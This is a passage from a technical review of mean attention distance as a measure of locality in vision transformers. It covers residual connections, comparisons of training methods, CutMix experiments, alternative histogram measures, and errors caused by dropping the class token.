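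In the highest layers, the distance plots show only long-range attention between patches, but the second result indicates that this model could classify images nearly as well without it. A head can therefore have a high mean attention distance and make little difference to classification.

Neither experiment removes heads according to their mean attention distance. Blocking long-range attention affects every head, and removing all attention between patches removes local and global heads together. In 2026, Yang and colleagues separated local and global heads in a video model by keeping only the half with the shorter or longer distances.

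### What a token depends on

The distance plots show what heads attend to in each layer. Raghu and colleagues also used effective receptive fields to measure what the tokens depend on.

They took the token at the centre of the image and calculated its gradient with respect to the input, which is how much each number in the token would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. For a pixel $x$ and a token with $C$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_C$, the effective receptive field is

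$$R(x) = \text{average over images of } \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} \right|$$

The absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out. Plotting $R$ for every pixel gives a map that is bright where the token is sensitive to the image. Raghu and colleagues made a map for each layer, averaged over 32 randomly selected images. They did the same for a ResNet, using the features at the centre of its grid.

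The ResNet's maps started small and grew gradually. The vision transformer's maps were larger in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through the network. But they also had a strong peak at the centre, because the token remained especially sensitive to its own patch even in layers where all heads attended widely.

To find out where the peak came from, Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement for ViT-B/32 on the output of each attention step, before the residual connection adds the token's previous state. In the later layers, the peak no longer dominated. The heads there bring in information from the entire image, as their distances suggest, and the residual connection then restores the emphasis on the token's own patch.

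The output of the MLPs, by contrast, had much the same peak before the residual connection as after it. This makes sense because the token that an MLP receives already contains its earlier state.

These maps use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. That can be quite different from the effect of covering a whole patch. The maps also describe only one central token, so they don't show what happens near the edge of the image.

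### How global heads can leave tokens local

Suppose the attention step in some layer gives every token the plain average of all 196 patches, so that every head in the layer has a mean attention distance of 116.5 pixels, the uniform baseline. Suppose also that each token's new state is 90% its previous state and 10% this average.

In the first layer, where each token starts with only its own patch, the average takes about 0.5% from each patch. After the residual connection, the token's own patch accounts for 90.05% of its state and every other patch for 0.05%. Its own patch counts about 1,765 times as much as any other, even though the heads weight all patches equally.

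*LT2* (2026), a study of language models, uses the same simple model of a residual connection and gives 90% to 99% as the typical share of the earlier state kept in trained models. Real layers are more complicated, since the value vectors and the output projection change the content as well as averaging it, but the arithmetic shows why mean attention distance can't measure how local a token is. The distance would be 116.5 pixels whether the residual connection kept 90% of the earlier state or none of it.

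A token can also depend mostly on other patches even when there is a strong peak at its own. After twelve such layers, the token's own patch still counts 78 times as much as any other, but its share is only 29%, while the other 195 patches together supply 71%. A map would show a bright square on a nearly black background.

### The share carried by the residual connection

Raghu and colleagues estimated the actual proportions by comparing lengths. If $z$ is the state that the residual connection carries forward and $f(z)$ is what the attention step or MLP adds to it, the norm ratio is

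$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

At a ratio of 4, for example, the earlier state is four times as long as the addition. If the two are at right angles, the addition turns the token's vector by only about 14 degrees.

"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" also measured the ratio between the norm of each skip connection and the norm of the output added to it. The ratios were much higher throughout a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet than in a ResNet. In the first half of the vision transformer, the attention steps and MLPs contributed a lot to the patch tokens, while the class token passed through mostly unchanged. This reversed abruptly about halfway through, after which the class token changed a lot and the patch tokens changed little.

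So the heads are all global in the layers where attention has relatively little effect on the patch tokens. This fits well with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding that a model can do without attention between patches in its last layers.

Walmer and colleagues checked whether other training methods produce the same shift. They used CKA to compare the content of the residual connection with the output of the attention step. In the two models trained on labels or captions, these were similar in the early layers and very different after a certain depth. In two models trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, they stayed similar throughout. The shift may therefore be specific to certain kinds of training, although CKA and the norm ratio measure different things, so a model could have a shift in one without the other.

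The norm ratio compares the lengths of vectors, and a vector's length doesn't measure how much information it carries. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, give an extreme example from a model with over a billion parameters. One of its register tokens was about ten times as long as any other token but almost identical for every image, because a few enormous values dominated it. The normalization before the attention step shrinks those values, and Lappe and Giese argue that the rest of the token does depend on the image. A patch token with a large constant part like this would have a high norm ratio even if attention had replaced most of what distinguished one image from another.

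A high norm ratio doesn't prove that the heads in a layer are unimportant, because even a small addition to a token can be valuable. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained small vision transformers with a penalty on the amount of information that each head adds to a token. Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. Allowing only roughly 1.4 bits for every ten patches improved accuracy by one or two percentage points.

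Raghu and colleagues tested the residual connections by training several models that each lacked them in one layer. The features before and after that layer had very little similarity, whereas in a normal vision transformer they are much alike. Accuracy fell by 4% when the connections were missing from a middle layer. This is good evidence that the residual connections carry features from low layers to high ones.

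### When tokens lose their place

If tokens stay tied to their patches, it should be possible to tell where in the image a last-layer token came from. Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare last-layer tokens with image patches at different positions. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch. Those from the edge were also similar to other patches along the edge. The ResNet's features were much less specific to their position.

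Residual connections don't guarantee this, however. Raghu and colleagues also trained a vision transformer that had residual connections but no class token, and that classified images from the average of all its patch tokens. Its final tokens were noticeably less tied to their patches. When they tried to classify images from a single patch token, the model with a class token did poorly, but in the model that averaged, one token from the highest layer did about as well as all of them together. This suggests that every token in that layer held information about the whole image.

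The difference probably arises because a network that classifies from the class token doesn't use the patch tokens' final states, so training doesn't push those states to represent the whole image. All of them contribute to the classification when the network uses their average instead.

Even in models with a class token, some patch tokens contain little information about their own patch. Lappe and Giese describe earlier work on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In its larger models, certain patch tokens from uninformative areas of the image contain information about the whole image instead. Mean attention distance still counts such a token at its original position. A head therefore gets a long distance when it attends to the token from the opposite corner and a short one when it attends from the next patch, though it receives the same image-wide information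 in both cases.

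## Using the measure to compare training methods

Researchers can calculate mean attention distance for any vision transformer with public weights, without training a model, so it has become a common way to compare training methods. These comparisons have found differences between methods, as well as several cases in which quite different heads have the same mean distance.

### Six ways to train the same network

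Walmer and colleagues compared models that share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. One model learned to predict labels. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. MoCo v3 and DINO learned to produce similar outputs for differently altered versions of the same image, usually called contrastive learning (DINO works slightly differently, but researchers tend to group the two). MAE and BEiT learned to fill in hidden patches of an image, called masked image modelling.

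In all six models, the average distance starts high and dips around layers 3 to 6. It then rises again in the four models trained on labels, captions or altered images. In MAE and BEiT, the last layers still contain both local and global heads.

Walmer and colleagues' results suggest that vision transformers don't simply attend locally first and globally later, as the 2020 plot is often summarized. Even in the model trained on labels, the layers with the shortest average distances come after layers with longer ones. In MAE and BEiT, the last layers aren't uniformly global. Heads with short distances do, however, become rare in the last layers of models trained on labels, captions or altered images.

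The training schedule alone can move the most local layers, those with the shortest mean attention distances, from late in the network to early. *Growing to See* (2026) compared ways of training DINOv3 on the same task. With ordinary training, the shortest distances came around layer 11. With two schedules that grow the network during training, they came around layers 3 to 6, and distances then increased across much of the rest of the network.

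Walmer and colleagues used models that other groups had already trained, which makes it harder to attribute a difference to the training task. Their code page, *vit analysis*, lists 20 models, from Small to Huge. The paper says BEiT was trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000-category collection, but the BEiT file names contain "pt22k", which suggests the much larger 22,000-category version. CLIP was trained on a different collection, of captioned images. Some of the differences between the six training methods could therefore come from the data.

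### What a layer's average hides

The dip is in the layer averages, so it may not mean that every head attends over shorter distances. If a 12-head layer averages 0.37 of the image's width instead of the uniform baseline of 0.52, four heads that attend only to an adjacent patch could account for the whole difference while the other eight stay at 0.52. This is a realistic possibility because all of Walmer and colleagues' models have fixed-offset heads.

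A box plot for each layer shows how much its heads vary, which a single average doesn't, without plotting a dot for every head. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) used box plots of distance and entropy for small models trained with MAE. Distance and entropy were both much lower than in a randomly initialised model, but according to the paper, this bias towards locality doesn't mean that every head attends to only a few nearby patches.

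### Long distances without variety

Two studies compared contrastive and masked training more directly. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) measured three ViT-Base models, one trained with labels (DeiT), one with contrastive learning (MoCo v3) and one with masking (SimMIM). *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) focused on MoCo v3 and SimMIM, also using ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet-1K. Both found much shorter attention distances in SimMIM's later layers than in MoCo v3's. Park and colleagues also compared six methods and found longer distances in MoCo, DINO and a MoCo variant than in SimMIM, BEiT and MAE.

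Xie and colleagues plotted the mean attention distance of each head and found both local and global heads in every layer of SimMIM. This agrees well with Walmer and colleagues' findings for MAE and BEiT. The two accounts seem to differ on models trained with labels or contrastive learning, because Xie and colleagues describe the lower layers as local and the higher ones as global, without mentioning high distances in the first layers. The difference is probably mostly in wording. Layers 3 to 6 are in the lower half of a 12-layer network, so a dip in attention distance there could fit both descriptions.

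Attention distances also vary within a single method, so one masked model can't represent masked training in general. Xie and colleagues trained several Swin transformers using SimMIM with different amounts of masking, and calculated how far hidden pixels were, on average, from the nearest visible one. When this average was between about 10 and 20 pixels, attention distances were short and accuracy after further training was highest.

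Park and colleagues found that in MoCo's later layers, two query patches from different parts of an image attended to almost exactly the same region, the outline of the main object. The same thing happened across heads and queries, and mean attention distance doesn't capture it. Walmer and colleagues had likewise found that many late heads that count as global attend to a sparse pattern of patches that repeats from query to query.

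To measure this, Park and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI), which captures how much a head's attention depends on the query:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{H(k) - \bar{H}}{\sqrt{\ln N \cdot H(k)}}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the individual queries' attention, and $H(k)$ is the entropy of the attention averaged over all queries. If every query has the same attention pattern, averaging changes nothing, so the two entropies are equal and NMI is 0. If every patch attends only to itself, $\bar{H}$ is 0 and $H(k)$ is $\ln N$, so NMI is 1. In the later layers, NMI was much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM.

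When all of a head's queries attend to the same object, the head's mean distance depends on where that object is in the image. If the object is small and central, the mean distance is below the uniform baseline, even though queries from across the image attend to the same place.

Park and colleagues argue that contrastive models gain less from being made larger because they waste capacity by repeating one pattern. When they restricted attention to nearby patches, accuracy fell if only a simple classifier was trained on the model's fixed features, but rose if the whole network was trained further. Whether longer distances were better therefore depended on how the model would be used.

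Calling a model global because of its attention distances can cause confusion. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (Riaz and Smeaton, 2025) links BEiT's accuracy on partly covered images to a dependence on global features, citing its attention distances. Park and colleagues had placed BEiT among the more local models. Both findings could be right, since Riaz and Smeaton used BEiT models trained further for classification, which may have lengthened the distances, but it is hard to tell without a shared reference value.

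### A small model with and without CutMix

Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained their own models, so they could change one factor at a time. Their transformer has 8 layers with 8 heads each and about 2.4 million parameters. It divides the 32 × 32-pixel images of CIFAR-100 into an 8 × 8 grid of patches.

The comparison covered three additions to a basic training procedure. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image fills. AutoAugment applies geometric and colour changes chosen by an earlier automated search. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct category to the others.

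For each head, Santiago Toledo and Martínez divided the mean attention distance by the grid's diagonal ($7\sqrt{2}$, or 9.90 patches) and the attention entropy by its maximum, $\ln 64$. They averaged both numbers over the same 5,000 test images for every model.

The order of averaging matters for entropy but not for distance. A head that attends to a single but different patch in each image has an entropy of 0 in every image. Averaging the attention matrices over images first would make the same head appear to spread its attention widely.

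The eight models cover every combination of the three additions.

| Additions | Accuracy | Distances of the 64 heads | Entropies of the 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.53% | 0.316–0.588 | 0.551–0.958 |
| Label smoothing | 49.19% | 0.315–0.463 | 0.635–0.948 |
| AutoAugment | 55.22% | 0.254–0.436 | 0.763–0.986 |
| AutoAugment, label smoothing | 55.60% | 0.210–0.449 | 0.644–0.967 |
| CutMix | 55.12% | 0.021–0.427 | 0.096–0.941 |
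| CutMix, label smoothing | 55.11% | 0.024–0.492 | 0.106–0.953 |
| CutMix, AutoAugment | 60.34% | 0.009–0.481 | 0.054–0.959 |
| All three | 63.38% | 0.008–0.482 | 0.047–0.975 |

Every model trained with CutMix has a head at 0.024 or below, and no model trained without it has one below 0.210. AutoAugment alone raised accuracy as much as CutMix alone did but produced no very local heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that CutMix produces the locality in these models. They suggest that CutMix forces the model to classify from part of an image, so the early layers learn to extract information from small areas.

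The gap is large enough to make it quite convincing that CutMix has an effect, even with only one training run per model. But their conclusion that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality looks too strong, because adding it lowered the minimum in all four comparisons, from 0.316 to 0.254, from 0.315 to 0.210, from 0.021 to 0.009 and from 0.024 to 0.008. On Tiny-ImageNet, another image collection, the minimum fell from 0.301 to 0.244 when they added CutMix, label smoothing and random colour changes together. They count that as an increase in locality, although it is slightly smaller than the fall from 0.316 to 0.254 that they treat as no effect.

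Training time could also have played a part. Each run stopped once accuracy on held-out images hadn't improved for 20 passes through the training data, so some models may have trained longer than others. Santiago Toledo and Martínez didn't track when local heads appear during training.

The minimum describes only one of the 64 heads. In the model with all three additions, the head at 0.008 is in the first layer. A distance that short means nearly all the attention stays on the query's own patch, although the paper describes the head as attending to a few immediately adjacent patches. The head therefore doesn't gather information from a neighbourhood the way a 3 × 3 convolution does. The other heads in the first layer also have short distances, and some of them may gather more from neighbouring patches.

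A head in which every patch attends to itself can still be important. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed heads one at a time from a 12-layer model. One such head was among the two first-layer heads whose removal most affected the model's predictions.

A patch's distance from itself is 0, so attention to the query's own patch lowers the mean distance. If $s$ is the average share of attention that queries give to their own patch, the mean distance is $(1 - s)$ times the average distance of the remaining attention. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) measured $s$ separately and found that patches in MAE attend to themselves more than those in contrastive and similar models, particularly in later layers. Some of the short distances in masked models may therefore come from patches attending to themselves, rather than from the rest of their attention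 covering shorter distances.

### What the numbers mean on an 8 × 8 grid

Santiago Toledo and Martínez's scale nominally runs from 0 to 1, but no head can reach 1, because only corner patches have another patch a full diagonal away.

| Attention pattern | Distance in patches | Distance on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Every patch attends to itself | 0 | 0 |
| Every patch attends to one direct neighbour | 1 | 0.101 |
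| All patches attend to the same central patch | 3.09 | 0.313 |
| Every patch attends evenly to all 64 | 4.14 | 0.418 |
| All patches attend to the same corner | 5.47 | 0.553 |
| Every patch attends evenly to the diagonally opposite quarter | 5.88 | 0.594 |
| Every patch attends to the corner farthest from it | 7.86 | 0.794 |

The value for the even pattern is the sum of the distances between all 64 × 64 pairs of patches, 16,943, divided by 4,096. For the shared corner, the 64 distances add up to 350.2. The largest possible value can be found by averaging over one quarter of the grid, because the other three quarters are mirror images of it.

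If all queries share one attention pattern, the mean distance must be between 0.313 and 0.553. It is then a weighted average of each patch's average distance to all patches in the grid, which is lowest for a central patch and highest for a corner patch. A value outside this range means that the head's attention depends on the query.

The head at 0.588, in the model trained without additions, is above both this range and the uniform baseline. Patches in different parts of the image must therefore attend to different places, which must tend to be on the far side of the image from each patch.

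This must also be true of the head's average pattern over the 5,000 images, because averaging the attention matrices before computing the distance gives the same result. So the head has a consistent tendency to attend across the image, based either on position or on content that tends to appear at particular positions.

No head in that model has an entropy below 0.551, the entropy of attention spread evenly over about ten patches, so the head with a distance of 0.588 can't be sending all its attention to a single far corner. It might attend roughly evenly to the opposite quarter of the image. Exactly even attention to that quarter would give a distance of 0.594 and an entropy of 0.67. Or each patch might give 45% of its attention to the farthest corner and spread the other 55% evenly over the whole grid, which would give a distance of 0.588 and an entropy of 0.70.

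A local head gives high scores to patches with similar position vectors. Another head could plausibly learn to give them low scores instead, and it would then attend to the far side of the image.

The same model's minimum of 0.316 is weaker evidence of attention to nearby patches than it appears. If every query attends evenly to the twelve patches closest to the centre of the image, the distance is 0.327 and the entropy is 0.60, even though the attention does not depend on the query's position. The subjects of photographs are often near the middle, so a trained head could easily do something similar. The AutoAugment model's minimum of 0.254 is below the range for shared patterns, so its most local head must favour patches near the query at least somewhat.

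### Three heads with the same mean distance

Three heads on the 8 × 8 grid can have almost exactly the same mean distance and very different patterns.

- In the even head, every query attends equally to all 64 patches.
- In the split head, every query gives 47.5% of its attention to itself and 52.5% to the corner farthest from it.
- In the mid-range head, every query divides its attention in the same proportions between two patches that are each four steps away in one direction and one step in the other. Both are at a distance of $\sqrt{17}$, or 4.12 patches. On this grid, every patch has at least two others at that distance.

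| Head | Mean distance | Entropy | Attention at under 3 patches | At 3 to 5.5 | At over 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.418 | 1.00 | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Split | 0.417 | 0.17 | 47.5% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Mid-range | 0.417 | 0.17 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Entropy easily separates the even head from the other two, but not the split head from the mid-range one. It depends only on the sizes of the attention weights, so moving the same weights to different patches leaves it unchanged. The split and mid-range heads also have the same mean distance, so they would share a point on a plot of distance against entropy, even though the mid-range head attends only to patches at that distance and the split head attends to none of them.

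The last three columns are a small histogram of attention by distance, and they distinguish all three heads. The mean distance can be roughly estimated from the histogram, which also shows whether the attention is in one group or two. The histogram takes very little extra computation, because calculating the mean already requires a table of distances and a matrix of attention weights. One adds up the weights within each range of distances, instead of multiplying each weight by its distance and adding up the results.

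A histogram needs a baseline just as the mean does. The even head has no preference for any distance, but 46% of its attention falls in the middle range because 46% of all pairs of patches are that far apart. Dividing each bar by the number of pairs in its range removes this effect and makes the even head's histogram flat. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers*, plot attention this way on a 14 × 14 grid, as the average weight per pair in each range. The divided histogram is better for finding a preference for certain distances, while the undivided one shows how much attention falls in each range.

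Li and colleagues developed a similar profile because, in their view, mean attention distance "averages out many spatial details". They group the patches around each query into square rings. Ring 0 is the query's own patch, ring 1 its eight neighbours, ring 2 the next sixteen, and so on, with fewer patches per ring near the edge of the image. For each ring they calculate the average attention per patch, then average over all queries that have such a ring. In the ViT-Base-sized model they examined, some early heads concentrated attention on ring 0 or ring 1 and others spread it across all rings, while all the heads in higher layers spread it across all rings.

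They also calculate an entropy from the ring profile instead of the individual weights, so it isn't interchangeable with attention entropy. A head that attends evenly to a query's eight neighbours has a ring entropy of 0, because all its attention falls in one ring. Its attention entropy is 0.39 for a query away from the edges of a 14 × 14 grid.

All these profiles average over queries, which can hide differences between parts of the image. *LevAttention* (2024) shows this variation with a histogram. For each query in a six-layer vision transformer, it adds up the attention within three steps, counted horizontally and vertically, and plots how many queries have each total. If half of a head's queries attended only nearby and the other half only far away, this plot would have two peaks. A histogram by distance would look the same for this head as for one in which every query split its attention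 between near and far.

Like the mean, these histograms leave out direction. They also don't show whether different queries attend to the same patches, which NMI measures. The even head has an NMI of 0 and the split head has an NMI of 0.70, because each query in the split head attends to itself and to a corner that depends on its position.

Even when distance and entropy agree, they may not show what a head does. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* compared heads that rebuild position information with heads that carry it forward, in the later layers of four models. In all four, the top two rebuilding heads attended nearer than the top two carrying heads, by between 0.05 and 0.87 patches, although one might expect them to attend farther away. The rebuilding heads also had lower entropy. Because each group had only one or two heads, the paper reports the direction of the difference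 without a statistical test, and it notes that these statistics don't explain what the rebuilding heads compute.

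## What leaving out the class token does to the number

The class token has no position in the image and therefore no distance to any patch, so researchers delete its row and column from the attention matrix before they multiply by distances. This discards both the attention from patches to the class token (the column) and the class token's own attention (the row). In the last layer, the class token's own attention is the only attention that affects the classification.

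### The missing share

The function in the widely copied Keras example by Roy Gosthipaty and Paul first slices out the class token, which leaves 196 weights per query on a 14 × 14 grid. According to a comment a few lines later, the weights add up to 1 because they come from a softmax. This is wrong because only the original 197 weights add up to 1. The remaining 196 add up to less, and the function doesn't rescale them.

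Let $c_i$ be the share of attention that query patch $i$ gives to the class token, $d_{ij}$ the distance from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $\tilde d_i$ the average distance of the query's attention to patches, after rescaling those weights to add up to 1. The function calculates

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, d_{ij} = (1 - c_i)\,\tilde d_i$$

If a query gives 40% of its attention to the class token and the rest to patches 100 pixels away on average, leaving out the class token without rescaling the other weights gives a mean distance of 60 pixels. This is equivalent to placing the class token at distance 0 from every patch, so a head looks more local the more it attends to the class token. A reader pointed this out in a comment under Raghu's original code and asked whether there was a reason not to rescale.

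The size of the error depends on how much attention the class token gets. Sun, Feng and Wang (2025), in *EDIT*, measured this in the small and base versions of DeiT III, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, and found that the class token consistently received more than 10 times as much attention as the average patch. With 196 patches, exactly 10 times the average would give the class token about 5% of the attention, which would reduce a mean distance of 100 pixels to 95. A 40% share would require about 131 times the average. The published figure is a lower limit, so it shows only that the error is at least about 5%. The error could be larger, especially in single heads, where the class token's share can be well above the average for the layer.

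The error can also distort comparisons between models. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul report that attention is less global in a model trained partly by distillation, in which it learns to match the predictions of another network, here a convolutional one. Besides the class token, the distilled model has a second token without a position, and the function removes both. Suppose each of these tokens receives 20% of the attention and the rest travels an average of 100 pixels in both models. The function then gives 80 pixels for the ordinary model and 60 for the distilled one. A convolutional teacher might well make attention more local, but if the comparison used this function, some of the difference could come from removing the second token.

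The rescaling has to be done separately for each query, because a head's average share isn't enough to correct its distance afterwards. Suppose half the queries give 80% of their attention to the class token and have a rescaled distance of 140 pixels, while the other half give it nothing and have a distance of 60. The average share is 40% and the average rescaled distance is 100, but the function returns 44, not 60% of 100. Dividing 44 by the remaining 60% gives 73, which is an average that weights each query by the attention it keeps on patches. That average is reasonable, but it isn't the usual one, which weights all queries equally.

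### What rescaling hides

Santiago Toledo and Martínez, in their study of CutMix, do rescale. They divide each weight by the total that the query gives to patches:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_{ik}}$$

The new weights add up to 1, so the result is a true average distance. Dividing by the patches' total gives exactly the same weights as blocking the class token before the softmax, so $\tilde A$ is the attention the head would give the patches, with the same input, if it couldn't attend to the class token.

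A model can behave very differently without its class token. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) ranks tokens by treating attention weights as the probabilities of a random walk between them. The class token ranks highest in almost all heads and layers, and blocking it causes an extreme drop in accuracy.

The mean distance doesn't show whether a head gives nearly all its attention to the class token. If the class token receives 95% of the attention, the distance describes only the other 5%. The table compares four heads on the 14 × 14 grid, ignoring the edges for the heads that attend to a neighbour.

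| Share to class token | Where the rest goes | Distance without rescaling | Distance with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Evenly to all patches | 116.5 pixels | 116.5 pixels |
| 95% | Evenly to all patches | 5.8 pixels | 116.5 pixels |
| 0% | One direct neighbour | 16 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 95% | One direct neighbour | 0.8 pixels | 16 pixels |

The second head has no preference for nearby patches. Without rescaling, it would still be among the most local heads in any plot, so low values are not always easy to interpret. A distance of 5.8 pixels is good evidence of local attention only if the weights add up to 1. With rescaling, the second head is indistinguishable from the first, although it mostly copies the class token's content into every patch.

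Attention entropy doesn't help if it uses the same rescaled weights, as it does in the CutMix study. The second head then has an entropy of 1, the value for perfectly even attention, but its entropy over all 197 tokens is 0.09.

The second head's effect on the network also depends on the layer. In the first layer, the class token is the same learned vector for every image, so the head adds nearly the same thing to every patch regardless of the image. In later layers, the class token contains information from the whole image, so a head that attends to it is global in a way that distances between patches don't measure.

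So a paper should report the rescaled distance together with the average share of attention that each head's patch queries give to the class token. Those two numbers distinguish all four heads in the table. The share is easy to calculate because it comes from the column that the code discards. A scatter plot of the two would show which distances are based on most of a head's attention and which on only a small part. If a distance is published without the share, it still helps to know whether the weights were rescaled.

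The problem disappears if patches can't attend to the class token. Sun and colleagues built a model in which patches attend only to each other and the class token collects information from them in a separate step. Each patch query's weights therefore add up to 1 over the patches alone.

### The last layer

The equations of Dosovitskiy and colleagues show what deleting the class token's row does. Their model makes its prediction from $y$, the normalized final state of the class token. Written out for the last layer, with $z_{\text{cls}}$ as the class token's state on entering it, the calculation is

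$$z'_{\text{cls}} = z_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{h} \sum_{j} A^{(h)}_{\text{cls},j}\, v^{(h)}_j\, W^{(h)}$$

$$y = \mathrm{LN}\big(z'_{\text{cls}} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\text{cls}}))\big)$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, $j$ runs over all tokens, and $W^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s part of the output projection. These equations use only the attention weights in the class token's row. The patches' keys help to set those weights and their values supply the content. Their queries don't appear, because a patch's query affects only that patch's own final state, which the model discards.

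In the last layer, only the class token's query affects the prediction. Mean attention distance omits this query and averages over the 196 patch queries. It follows from the equations that one could replace the attention weights in all 196 patch rows of that layer, and so move the distance anywhere between 0 and its maximum, without changing any prediction.

Training doesn't shape these patch queries directly either. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that most vision transformers put the class token and the patches through the same operations, so both use the same query matrix in each head. In the last layer, the classification error depends on that matrix only through the class token's query, so the 196 patch queries are computed with a matrix trained for the class token.

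In *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026) added an adjustable preference for nearby patches to every layer. The preference needs coordinates, so they apply it only between patches and set it to zero for the class token. As a result, its parameters in the last layer receive no training signal. They also found that patch tokens in a classifier lose their local detail with depth and become more similar to the class token. A patch query in the last layer could therefore be close to the class token's query and attend to much the same places. The head's mean distance would then mostly reflect where the main object is.

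The last layer is a small part of most plots, supplying 16 of the 384 dots for ViT-Large. It matters more in the 2021 comparison with ResNets, which plots only the two highest layers for the top of the network, so half of those curves come from queries that have no effect on the output. Santiago Toledo and Martínez classify from the class token alone and plot layers 1, 2, 7 and 8. Their main result is unaffected because the most local head is in layer 1. Their observation that the deepest layers of the CutMix model come to resemble those of the basic model is less well supported, because it relies partly on layer 8, the last layer.

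Leaving out the last layer, as Heo and colleagues do, is the simplest remedy. It is also possible to measure the class token's query without giving it a position. If $a_j$ is its attention to patch $j$, rescaled to add up to 1 over the patches, the average distance between two patches drawn at random with these weights is

$$S = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} a_j\, a_k\, d_{jk}$$

$S$ is 0 when the class token attends to a single patch and 116.5 pixels when it attends evenly to the whole grid. $S$ measures how spread out the attention is, so it doesn't replace mean attention distance, but it does describe attention that the model uses.

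### Models that use their patch tokens

Some models average all the final patch tokens and classify from the result. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well as a class token, once the learning rate is right. Every patch query in the last layer then affects the prediction, but the distance still relates to the output in an odd way. Before the MLP, the average over patches of what a head adds is

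$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j} \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{ij}\Big) v_j$$

When the model averages the patch tokens, a head's direct contribution depends on the average attention that each patch $j$ receives, regardless of which patches attend to it. That average is $1/N$ whether every patch attends only to itself or evenly to all patches. These two heads therefore make the same direct contribution, although their mean attention distances are 0 and 116.5 pixels. Their effects differ only through the MLP and the normalization, which work on each token separately before the model averages them.

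The measure suits dense prediction best. In segmentation, for instance, the model labels every part of the image, using each patch's final state at that patch's position. Whether a patch query attends nearby or far away in the last layer therefore directly affects the label there. Hajimiri and colleagues wanted a classifier with good patch tokens for segmentation, so they added a parameter-free attention step just before classification. In this step, the class token collects information from the final patch states, so the last layer's patch queries affect the prediction. Together with the preference for nearby patches, this step raised segmentation scores on the ADE20K image collection by more than 6 points for a tiny model and more than 4 for a base model.

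The training task matters in the same way. MAE and BEiT learn by filling in hidden patches, so their training depends on the final patch tokens. The other four models that Walmer and colleagues compared learn from the class token. In the last layer, only MAE and BEiT keep a mixture of local and global heads. Part of this difference may arise because training shaped that layer's patch queries in MAE and BEiT but not in the other four models. This can't explain the differences in earlier layers.

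### Patches that no longer stand for their place

Using mean attention distance to measure locality also assumes that a patch token contains information about its patch, which isn't true of the tokens that larger DINOv2 models use for image-wide information. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found such tokens in several vision transformers, with about ten times the norm (vector length) of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, they make up 2.37% of patch tokens, or about six on a 16 × 16 grid. They become distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appear mostly in uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens.

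Linear classifiers trained on single tokens identified a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from a high-norm one.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more models, taking the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each. Each pair in the table lists the number for ordinary patches first, then the number for high-norm ones.

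| Model | Exact position found | Average error in patches | Error if always guessing the centre | ImageNet accuracy from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 0.67 / 7.41 | 14.15 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 1.07 / 1.27 | 14.15 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT III, medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 4.29 / 3.88 | 5.35 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 3.87 / 6.38 | 5.35 | 59.2% / 69.5% |

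The giant model fits the original account well, although even its high-norm tokens retain rough information about their original position. More surprisingly, the ordinary patches in the last two models are nearly as hard to locate as the high-norm ones, with an error not much better than always guessing the centre. Both models produce their output from the class token, so neither needs position in the final patch states. Most patches may therefore lose positional information by the end of such a network. However, these are linear tests on final states, and earlier layers could give quite different results.

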